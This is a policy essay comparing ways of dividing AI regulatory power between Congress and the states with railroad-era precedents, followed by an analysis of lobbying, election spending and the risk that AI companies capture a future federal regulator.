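The Congress that meets in January could divide power over AI between itself and the states in several ways, and earlier Congresses and courts tried versions of most of them on railroads. The results are a useful guide only where AI shares the conditions that produced them.

### What one historical case can show

Wisconsin's train crews lost their right to cab curtains in 1926 because Congress had given the ICC power over every part of a locomotive, even though the ICC had made no rule about curtains. A broad federal AI law could likewise void state protections even if the federal agency made no rules to replace them. Other railroad problems had causes that AI mostly lacks. Small stations often paid high rates because only one railroad served them, whereas a business in a small town can buy the same AI models as one in Chicago.

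Congress passed a railroad law less than fifteen weeks after *Wabash*, which shows that it can fill a regulatory gap quickly, but one case can't show how often it does. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Congress fills such gaps within a year 90% of the time or 30% of the time. After seeing one gap filled within a year, they should be 75% confident in the higher figure. If a second gap then stayed open past a year, their confidence should fall to 30%.

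More cases would help only if they were not chosen by their outcomes. A list of famous preemption laws omits the industries that Congress left to the states, so it makes preemption look more common than it is.

### What writers on AI policy take from history

Most writers who use history to argue about AI preemption say little about railroads. Fu and Phillips-Robins focus instead on aviation, food labels, car emissions, nuclear power and medicines. They find that Congress seldom preempts state law without a federal replacement, and they identify three usual reasons for preemption: state rules conflict in a national industry, one state's rule is about to become the national rule, or the subject needs federal expertise.

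In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought that only the last of these clearly applied to AI, and only to model development. Their assessment of the other two needs updating because one state's rule has since spread. California's frontier law became the template for New York's and Illinois's. But Fu and Phillips-Robins also say that the rule has to be a bad one to justify preemption, and OpenAI doesn't seem to think this one is, since it wants more states to copy Illinois's law.

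In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) lists railroads with nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet. He argues that Congress and the states divided power over each technology step by step, and that preemption "invariably" came after the federal government had decided how to regulate. The curtain case is an exception, because the ICC had made no decision about curtains. If, as Bullock says, nobody has tried a sweeping early settlement, history can't show that one would fail.

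His argument about prediction is better. Early power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers, so nobody in the 1880s could have sensibly divided authority over long-distance power lines. People deciding today who should regulate AI in 2036 have a similar problem.

In a 2026 article carried by the R Street Institute, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer object to comparing AI with the technologies of the agrarian and industrial ages. They argue that even the richest AI companies can't afford to train a model to two standards. But they also rely on an industrial comparison, a 1981 ruling against Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks.

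Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, cites the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 as a precedent for preemption, quoting its requirement that safety rules be "nationally uniform to the extent practicable". The same section lets states regulate a subject until a federal rule covers it. Thierer wants Congress to expressly preempt state rules on frontier models and put the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge. If preemption came before the center had any rules, states would have less room to regulate than under the 1970 act.

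*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) uses steamboats and meat inspection to criticise SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. An 1838 law required steamboat inspections, but left judges to appoint the inspectors and didn't define what was safe. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. Congress passed detailed standards 33 days later but still relied on local officials to apply them. It created a central inspection service in 1871.

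Lindsey concludes that AI needs precise rules and a central, expert regulator. But all three steamboat laws were federal, so they are evidence that scattered inspectors can apply one law badly, which is a different problem from having several state laws. Lindsey's account of meat inspection also gives reason to be wary of central regulators, because the largest packers came to support the federal law once taxpayers agreed to pay for it.

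Other writers use railroads to answer different questions, and their comparisons don't settle how Congress should treat state AI laws. History News Network's *Old Concepts for New Concerns* compares railroads with the internet, and Reason treats the ICC as a warning against federal regulation of technology. In *The Hidden Legal Engine of Progress* (2025), Dean Ball, who drafted much of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, describes how northern courts made farmers fence in their livestock instead of making railroads fence their tracks. He thinks common law could similarly adapt to AI without many new statutes.

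Some supporters of preemption use comparisons other than railroads. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) uses airlines, food labels and trucking.

### Where AI resembles the railroads

Frontier AI has an even more national market than railroads had. After *Wabash*, states kept power over local rates for decades because courts could distinguish a trip within Illinois, such as Cairo to Chicago, from a trip to New York. A model that a company trains once and sells everywhere has no local part. Fu and Phillips-Robins, like Thierer, therefore suggest dividing power differently, with the federal government regulating how companies develop models and states regulating how people use them.

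The railroad cases suggest that state rules about the use of AI will also affect its development. Minnesota's limit on local fares soon forced the Northern Pacific to cut its interstate ones too. Suppose Ohio let hospitals use only AI models that had passed a particular safety test. The rule would be about use, but developers who wanted to sell to Ohio's hospitals would have to run the test, and might have to retrain a model that failed. Federal regulators would then have the same reason for overriding Ohio as the ICC had for overriding Texas.

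Large companies dominate both industries, but in different ways. A railroad often had a monopoly in one place, while the few frontier AI developers compete for the same customers across the country. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names only four that would have been audited under the June draft: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

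AI companies could still gain the kind of power that railroads had over businesses that depended on them. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) warns that companies controlling chips, cloud computing or models could shut out rivals that need them. It recommends that regulators require access on non-discriminatory terms. It bases this recommendation on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but the Interstate Commerce Act required much the same of railroads. The state frontier laws don't address this problem.

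States acted first in both industries, but they have had much less time to regulate AI. By 1887 most states had railroad commissions, some of them more than ten years old. Only three states have frontier AI laws, and two of those laws have yet to take effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins think preemption is easiest after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. The frontier AI laws are not entrenched, but they don't conflict much either.

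Industry support for a single national rule depends on what the rule says and what the states would do otherwise, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Car makers treated California's emission limits as a special case and asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania considered their own limits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the 2025 AI moratorium for the sake of consistency, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, even though the moratorium contained no national rule. AI companies are also divided, as railroads were. For example, OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts reviews that Anthropic praised.

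The comparison is weakest on the states' own interests. The Granger states were mostly customers of railroads that outsiders had paid for, so they could cut rates partly at other people's expense. California, by contrast, would lose jobs and taxes if its law drove AI developers away. AFTF, a group that campaigns for a federal framework, argues that the state's concentration of developers gives its laws national effect, but that concentration also gives California a reason not to be too strict.

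New York and Illinois have less to lose from regulating AI than California does, and in that respect they are closer to the Granger states. Both adopted shorter reporting deadlines and higher maximum fines than California, and Illinois also required audits. But three states are too few to establish a pattern, and legislators in New York and Illinois may simply have improved on California's earlier law.

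### Where it does not

Most railroad law regulated prices, while the frontier AI laws aim to prevent catastrophes. When Texas kept freight rates from Dallas low, Texas merchants gained and Louisiana's lost. If California's law prevents a cyberattack, people in every state benefit. A state acting only for its own residents would thus tend to demand too little safety if it also bore much of the cost. *Shreveport* is therefore a poor guide to state AI laws, and the cases on couplers and train crews are more useful.

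Even railroad safety differs from AI safety in how quickly anyone can learn whether a law works. Coupling cars injured thousands of trainmen a year, so the effect of better couplers was visible within a few years. Catastrophes on the scale the frontier laws define should be very rare. Suppose the chance of one is 2% a year and a law halves it. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% with the law and 82% without it, so ten such years would be almost no evidence of whether the law had helped.

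Some writers treat this uncertainty as a reason to wait. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology forecasts are too unreliable to justify early statutes, and proposes that judges apply existing common law case by case. Lindsey gives a supporting example from Britain, which in 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the rules for steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but they also applied to much lighter cars until 1896.

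Common law is a poor substitute for the frontier laws, however, because it works mainly by making companies pay for harm. A developer worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it. Ball, who generally favours common law, concedes that for this reason it often deals badly with catastrophic risks.

Physical borders mattered to railroads in a way they don't to AI. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) imagines two states that require different locomotives, so every train has to stop at the state line. The railroad could at least change locomotives there, but an AI developer can't easily swap models whenever a customer's laptop crosses a border. Frazier and Thierer also fear that a small change in training to satisfy one state could alter the answers people get everywhere.

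That is a strong objection to state laws that dictate how a model behaves, but a weak one to the frontier laws, which mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. Companies can do both without retraining a model.

AI also changes much faster than railroads did. Janney's coupler was still useful when the federal coupler law passed, twenty years after he patented it. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. By then, a model just above the operations threshold would be exempt. SB 53 avoids this problem by dropping the cost test, but its fixed number of operations could also become outdated as training methods improve.

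The speed of AI development is a reason to have rules that regulators can revise quickly, and either a state or a federal agency could write them. It is also a reason not to wait years for a court to decide which government's rules apply.

National security gives the federal government a stronger claim over frontier AI than it had over most railroad questions, though President Wilson did take control of the railroads during the First World War. Thierer points out that state officials lack classified intelligence about threats, and Fu and Phillips-Robins think federal agencies can attract technical experts more easily than states can. Federal expertise is a good reason for federal testing of models that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it isn't by itself a reason to prevent Illinois from also receiving incident reports.

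### Four ways to divide power

The railroad record is most useful for comparing the details of different laws. Suppose Illinois is auditing frontier developers when Congress passes an AI law on 1 March 2028, and any federal audit rule takes effect a year later. Companies then start letting AI models run biology laboratories, a danger that no federal rule covers.

| Design | Audits in the first year | Audits after that | Could Illinois regulate AI-run laboratories? |
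|---|---|---|---|
| State law removed, with no federal rule | None | None | No |
| Federal ceiling, with an agency in charge of the whole field | None, unless Congress delays the preemption | Federal | No |
| State law valid until a federal rule covers the subject | Illinois's | Federal | Yes, until a federal rule covers them |
| Federal floor | Illinois's | Federal, plus any stricter Illinois requirements | Yes |

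### Removing state law without a federal rule

The proposed 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. The *Wabash* decision left shippers without protection from unfair interstate rates, and the federal hours law of 1907 left some train crews without a limit on their working hours for a year. These cases suggest that state AI protections would lapse immediately, but they don't show how long it would take for federal protections to replace them.

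Congress responded quickly to *Wabash*, but it has filled other regulatory gaps slowly or not at all. In 1927, the Supreme Court barred states from regulating the price of power sold across state lines, and Congress did not fill the gap until 1935. The 1978 law stopped states from regulating air fares, and nearly fifty years later no government sets ordinary domestic fares. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Bullock also cites, began in 1998 as a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

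Airline deregulation is closer to the AI moratorium than *Wabash* is in one important respect, because Congress chose to leave air fares unregulated, whereas a court created the gap in railroad regulation after both chambers had already passed bills to regulate interstate rates. The moratorium would also have weakened the pressure for a federal law. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that industries tend to accept federal rules when they fear a growing number of state ones, and AI companies would have had no such fear for ten years.

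But the moratorium was much broader than the airline law. Bullock notes that after 1978 states could still regulate lost luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences. The more state AI laws Congress removed, the more people would have reason to demand replacements.

A long gap is therefore more likely, but a disaster could end it quickly, as the *Henry Clay* fire did. The gap might also be less complete than the railroad cases suggest. Since June 2026 federal officials have influenced the release of frontier models without a new statute, and the moratorium would have let injured people sue under general state law.

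A court could create a similar gap without Congress. Rubenstein writes in *Federalism & Algorithms* that federal law can preempt state law but "the absence of federal law cannot." That is right about preemption, but Illinois lost *Wabash* under the dormant commerce clause when no federal law existed. If a court struck down SB 53 on that ground, anyone who wanted to replace it would at least have several bills to start from, as people did in 1886.

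### A federal ceiling with an agency

The Transportation Act of 1920 gave the ICC broad power over rates, and the Supreme Court later found that the ICC had similar power over locomotives. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a comparable role in frontier AI, and the Senate draft that Stan describes might too. The June 2026 draft was a temporary version, limited to three years.

Judging by the railroads, this design would produce a single set of rules, but whether they were stricter or weaker than the state laws they replaced would depend on the agency. If it was slow to notice a new danger, states could not act in the meantime, just as Wisconsin could not require curtains. A cautious agency could also hold up useful technology, as the ICC did with the Southern Railroad's grain car. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a modern example of a regulator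 that critics blame for slowing innovation. Companies that support a ceiling because they want less regulation could be disappointed.

This prediction could overstate the risk of gaps. Courts are now more reluctant to find that a federal law occupies a whole field, and the FRONTIER Act lists the subjects it would take from the states. A state might therefore still be able to regulate AI-run laboratories directly. But if Congress gave an agency general authority over "frontier AI safety" and said nothing about the states, the curtain case would be a strong reason to worry about gaps.

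### State law until a federal rule arrives

No current AI bill quite copies the 1970 railroad safety act, but Bullock's proposal is close. He wants Congress to preempt state law only on the subjects it regulates. A federal law on transparency and whistleblowers, for example, would displace only the parts of SB 53 on those subjects. Illinois's offer to accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own law is similar, except that the state decides whether the standard is good enough.

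Under this design, states would keep their protections while federal officials worked on replacements. Companies that disliked the state rules would have a reason to want federal ones. The main drawback would be lawsuits over whether a federal rule covered the same subject as a state rule.

The dispute over federal preemption of state railroad laws has lasted more than fifty years. RealClearPolicy's *Congress Must Preempt State Railroad Regulation* (2026) criticizes a New Jersey law that extends some passenger-train rules to freight trains. It says that federal regulations already cover those subjects, and that a 1973 statute barred New Jersey and several other states from setting crew sizes for freight trains. If this is right, federal law already ruled out the New Jersey law when it passed, but someone will still have to go to court to establish that.

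Such delays would do more harm in AI. The Supreme Court decided *Easterwood* five years after the accident at the crossing, and the crossing had not changed much by then. An argument about today's frontier models may no longer matter in five years. Congress could reduce the problem by making the federal agency specify which state rules each federal rule displaces.

If applied to AI, the 1970 act would also give states less lasting power than they have over trains. Its exception for essentially local hazards would rarely apply to frontier AI, so a weak federal rule could permanently displace a strong state one. An agency that wanted to help developers could displace state rules by issuing a minimal rule on every subject the states regulated.

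### A federal floor

Trahan's November outline would set federal minimums and let states go further. Railroad history provides little direct evidence about this design, because courts usually read federal safety laws as displacing stricter state laws, such as New York's limit on telegraph operators' hours.

In the train-length case, Arizona's limit determined the length of trains as far away as El Paso. A frontier developer would have an even stronger reason than a railroad to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. A federal floor could therefore let the most demanding state set something close to a national standard.

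A federal minimum would not prevent states from adopting incompatible rules, however. If Massachusetts and California each went beyond it by requiring a different change to the same model, a developer might be unable to comply with both laws. Courts could strike down one or both under the dormant commerce clause, as they did with Arizona's limit on train length, but only after a long case.

The prediction also assumes that Congress would keep the federal standard as a floor even after a state went far beyond it. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that overrode it. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that many experts thought Vermont's labels would confuse shoppers, so Congress might be slower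 to override an AI safety law that experts supported. But a state that relied on a federal floor would have no guarantee that Congress would keep letting states exceed it.

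## Evidence on whether a federal AI regulator would be captured

Whatever Congress decides about state laws, a federal agency would probably have to apply the national rules, and AI companies would try to influence it. Because that agency doesn't exist, nobody can compare its decisions with what the companies requested, the way historians have for the ICC. Most of the evidence so far is about who is trying to write the law. There is less evidence about who would gain from it, and only indirect evidence about whether companies would later dominate the agency.

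### What the companies have asked for

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws in exchange for voluntary testing. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025) that companies that let a federal institute review their models could receive "liability protections including preemption". Fortune (2025) reported that the proposed framework would not set any rules. That September, Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses.

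OpenAI changed its approach after Congress failed to act. By May 2026 it was lobbying states to pass safety laws "that the industry can live with", according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, and it endorsed Illinois's mandatory audits. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), he wrote that states could create a national standard by passing laws that mirror one another, though he still preferred a federal law. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

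Anthropic, by contrast, urged Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the bill would preempt some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above roughly the same thresholds that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe.

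Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, called Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), he argued that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic replied that the bill contained policies it had promoted openly since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said after the criticism that it would revise the draft.

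The large companies also disagree with one another, as Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, show by comparing their policy statements:

| Company | State laws | Stopping a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Preempt only if federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal | A new agency could block dangerous models | Yes, with random assignment of assessors among its ideas |
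| OpenAI | Matching state laws should lead to a national standard | Not addressed | Yes |
| Google | No explicit position | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Yearly, at first checking whether companies followed their own process |
| Microsoft | Criticises the current patchwork | The government would license models | Outside testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No position listed | Opposes review before release | Not mentioned |

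Microsoft's main proposals date from 2023, so they may not reflect its current view.

### Why wanting a federal law is not capture

A company can support a federal law because it expects something worse without it. Suppose compliance would cost a developer $5 million a year under one federal law, $20 million under ten different state laws, and nothing if there were no law. While the developer thinks Congress might block state laws without passing a federal one, it asks Congress to do that. Once it expects the ten state laws, it asks for the federal law instead. It would make the same requests whether the federal law protected the public well or badly.

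OpenAI's change of strategy fits this pattern, as does Charles Francis Adams's support for a railroad commission when he feared that Congress would pass something stricter.

Evidence of capture in the writing of a law would have to show that a company obtained a clause that weakened public protection, and that legislators adopted it because of the company's influence. Anthropic's draft shows that the company tried to write the law, but not that it succeeded or meant to weaken protection. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan is also a poor example of an industry-written bill, because Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

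In one report, Newsquawk relayed a claim by unnamed sources that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on hold. If the claim is accurate, Anthropic had something close to a veto, but a company could use such influence to strengthen a bill as well as to weaken it.

### Lobbying and election spending

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). AI developers' own spending has grown quickly. Anthropic's federal lobbying spending rose from $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) to $1.97 million in the second (Quartz, 2026), and OpenAI's rose from $1 million to $1.2 million.

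OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, slightly more than the $5.8 million Axios reported for the same quarter of 2025 in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

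These totals don't show how much the companies spent on preemption. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying also covered export controls and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Election spending is easier to connect to preemption because the main groups have stated positions on regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, with substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures in *AI super PACs' biggest general election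 bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, over $180 million. That figure counts what AI companies and wealthy individuals gave to political groups, including groups that don't disclose their donors, and the recipients had not spent all of it. Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action. But Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections.

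The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act. Public First's spending contradicts AI safety campaigner Brendan Steinhauser's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

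So far the spending has produced few visible victories. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the losing candidate in South Carolina's Senate race, and most Republicans supported by either network lost. The industry also lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

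But election results could understate the industry's influence. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result. A donor might still value the goodwill of a representative who will probably be in Congress for another ten years. Some of the money is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

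### Would large developers gain?

A rule can help large companies if it costs every company about the same. Suppose that writing a safety framework, hiring auditors and filing reports costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 2% for one with $500 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* says that large laboratories already meet all of OpenAI's proposed requirements, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that companies promote their own practices as standards because they know some competitors will struggle to meet them.

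The state frontier laws put most of their duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up with $50 million would avoid nearly all of the cost and gain a small advantage over OpenAI. But the laws could still protect the largest developers from medium-sized competitors. If a developer's revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million and it then had to pay the full $10 million, compliance would cost half of its extra revenue.

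Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study which found that, under Europe's privacy law, profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. This is good evidence that regulation can favour large companies. It's weaker evidence about laws like SB 53, because most of the European law's duties have no comparable revenue threshold. Perault and Ramaswamy also wrote before California and New York enacted their current laws.

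The same article quotes an official estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on discrimination by automated systems, could cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate covers government bodies that use AI, so it can't show how a law on frontier AI would affect competition between developers.

Economists could try to repeat the share-price studies of the Interstate Commerce Act for a federal AI law, but the data would be limited and hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies in September 2026. Google and Meta have publicly traded shares, but their prices also depend on advertising and many other things. As in the railroad studies, prices might also move before a law passes because investors expect it, or rise because they had feared a stricter one.

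A better test would follow developers just below and just above the $500 million revenue threshold for several years. If many stopped growing as they approached it, or sold themselves to larger companies, that would suggest the law was protecting incumbents. But there are so few frontier developers that even this test might not give a clear answer.

### How companies could come to dominate an agency

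Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak regulation or none at all. Fifteen said companies gain influence through agenda-setting, which means helping to decide which problems officials work on. These opinions predate any state frontier AI law, so they are more useful as a list of possible routes to capture than as a measure of how much capture has happened.

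Later work has focused on the features of AI that make capture easier. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a 2025 article in which Thomas Metcalf points to fast innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and how much more those companies know than regulators do.

The knowledge gap could matter even if every official were honest. An agency that wanted to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon would need access to the model, people who understood it and a lot of computing power, all of which the developer has. In his July essay, Lehane argued that federal experts should do technical reviews partly because they could "work closely with our teams". Meta would go further and have companies lend technical staff to the government while a model was still in training. This could improve the tests, but officials who relied on borrowed staff might find it hard to tell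 when those staff were wrong.

An agency could hire its own experts, but many of the best candidates would come from frontier developers and could later return to them for higher pay. An official who hoped to return might avoid offending a future employer, but might also be the only person who noticed that a developer's test was useless. Counting the people who changed jobs therefore can't establish capture. Researchers would have to check whether former employees treated their old companies more leniently than other officials did.

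Auditors have a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, and Illinois has a similar rule for auditors. Both rules still leave evaluators and auditors with a reason to please clients who might rehire them. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from one developer, and its chance of being rehired is 90% after a favourable report but 50% after a harsh one. The harsh report would reduce its expected income the following year by $800,000, even though its fee for the report was fixed.

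Google has proposed an industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models. Government supervision of a private body protects the public only if officials check what it does. The railroads' rate bureaus are a worrying precedent, because the ICC never asked to see the western railroads' 1932 agreement.

The secrecy of the current federal testing rules is the most worrying sign of capture so far. OpenAI has said it took part in discussions that helped shape the testing framework. The administration then declined to publish its rules, which the leading companies have reportedly read. A smaller developer can't easily object to a rule it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test for hacking ability might help people cheat on it or misuse it, but that doesn't explain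 why the government would need to hide deadlines, grounds for refusal or rights of appeal.

There is also strong evidence that frontier developers do not already control federal officials. In June 2026 the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its best models, a use that LawAI, a legal research institute, calls unprecedented. An agency that served AI developers as a group would hardly have done this. It could still have favoured particular companies, since Anthropic's rivals may have benefited, but that possible benefit isn't evidence that they arranged the withdrawal.

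### Capture in the states

Leaving AI regulation to the states would not prevent AI companies from influencing it. OpenAI lobbies state legislatures directly, and super PACs on both sides spent money on state elections in 2026, as Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Meta set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials, according to a New York Times figure cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

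Boondoggle's *Beware Corporations Whining About a 'Patchwork of State Laws'* argues that preemption helps lobbyists because they can concentrate on Congress instead of dozens of legislatures. This is partly right. Developers tend to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so without preemption a company would have to persuade California, New York and Illinois all to keep their rules weak. If it has a 30% chance of persuading any given legislature, it has a 30% chance with Congress but less than a 3% chance of persuading all three states, assuming each decides independently.

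The states don't decide independently, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. A company that shaped the original law could influence many states with little more lobbying than it would take to influence one.

States are also more vulnerable than Congress to a company that wants strict rules to hold back its rivals. The company would need to win in only one large state, and if it had the same 30% chance in each of the three, it would have a 66% chance of winning at least one. Perault and Ramaswamy worry that large companies could use a state's law against challengers from elsewhere. Stigler's evidence that organised interests also influenced state limits on truck weights supports their concern.

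### Which safeguards the ICC's history supports

If the government assigned evaluators at random, a developer could still pay for the evaluation but couldn't reward a friendly evaluator with more work. The ICC never had a comparable system, so its history can't show whether this would work. That history does support giving a regulator its own source of evidence, because the ICC came to rely heavily on what the railroads presented. Random assignment would do little to prevent capture if nearly all the evaluators had trained at the same few laboratories and shared those laboratories' assumptions.

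Railroad history offers evidence both for and against publication. If the ICC had obtained and published the 1932 rate agreement, shippers could have challenged it long before the Justice Department did. But published prices can also help a cartel detect cheating. Boehm notes that the ICC later made truckers post their rates where competitors could see them and limited how often truckers could change those rates. This objection is weaker for AI because safety reports don't usually reveal prices. An agency should probably also publish its reasons for allowing or blocking a model, since readers can't tell from a company's own report whether officials treated the company fairly.

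State enforcement would help if a federal agency ignored clear violations. Louisiana's railroad commission proved useful as an outside complainant when it brought the Shreveport case to the ICC, but it still needed the ICC to agree with it. A state attorney general who could sue over violations of a federal AI rule would depend less on the agency, at least until federal officials brought their own case. The state would still be enforcing whatever rule Congress or the agency had written, so its lawsuits would do little to constrain a developer that had obtained a weak rule.

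The ICC's history better supports letting states keep some power. If states had kept control of local rates in the 1940s, the railroads would have gained less from a friendly ICC. But Texas had used that control to favour its own cities, so state power can protect one group at another's expense. For AI, states could keep the power to require incident reports and investigate developers, which would be less likely to cause conflict than a power to demand changes to a model.

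An expiry date would force Congress to review the agency's record. The ICC had none, and a deadline might have made it harder for the railroads to defend the agency as they did in 1950. But it could also have given them a regular opportunity to bargain for better terms, and Congress might have renewed the law without looking closely. The ICC's history doesn't show which was more likely. If Congress sets an expiry date for a federal AI law, it should at least make clear that preempted state laws take effect again when the federal law ends, so that companies don't gain by blocking a renewal.

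### What would count as evidence

A single decision would prove little, because an agency can agree with a company for good reasons. These observations would count for capture if they recurred, especially if internal records showed that companies had brought them about:

- The agency adopts the largest developers' proposals over its own experts' objections, without giving a convincing reason.
- Evaluators who find serious problems get less work afterwards.
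- New developers fail reviews that established ones pass on similar evidence, as new truckers struggled to get certificates from the ICC.
- The agency lobbies Congress to remove state laws or to exempt developers from antitrust law, without having checked what its own rules achieve.

These would count against it:

- The agency refuses requests that most large developers support, as the ICC did with rate increases in the 1910s.
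- It penalises large and small developers alike for similar violations, and publishes its reasons.
- Independent evaluators repeat its tests and reach similar conclusions.
- Medium-sized developers keep growing past the revenue threshold and compete with the largest ones.
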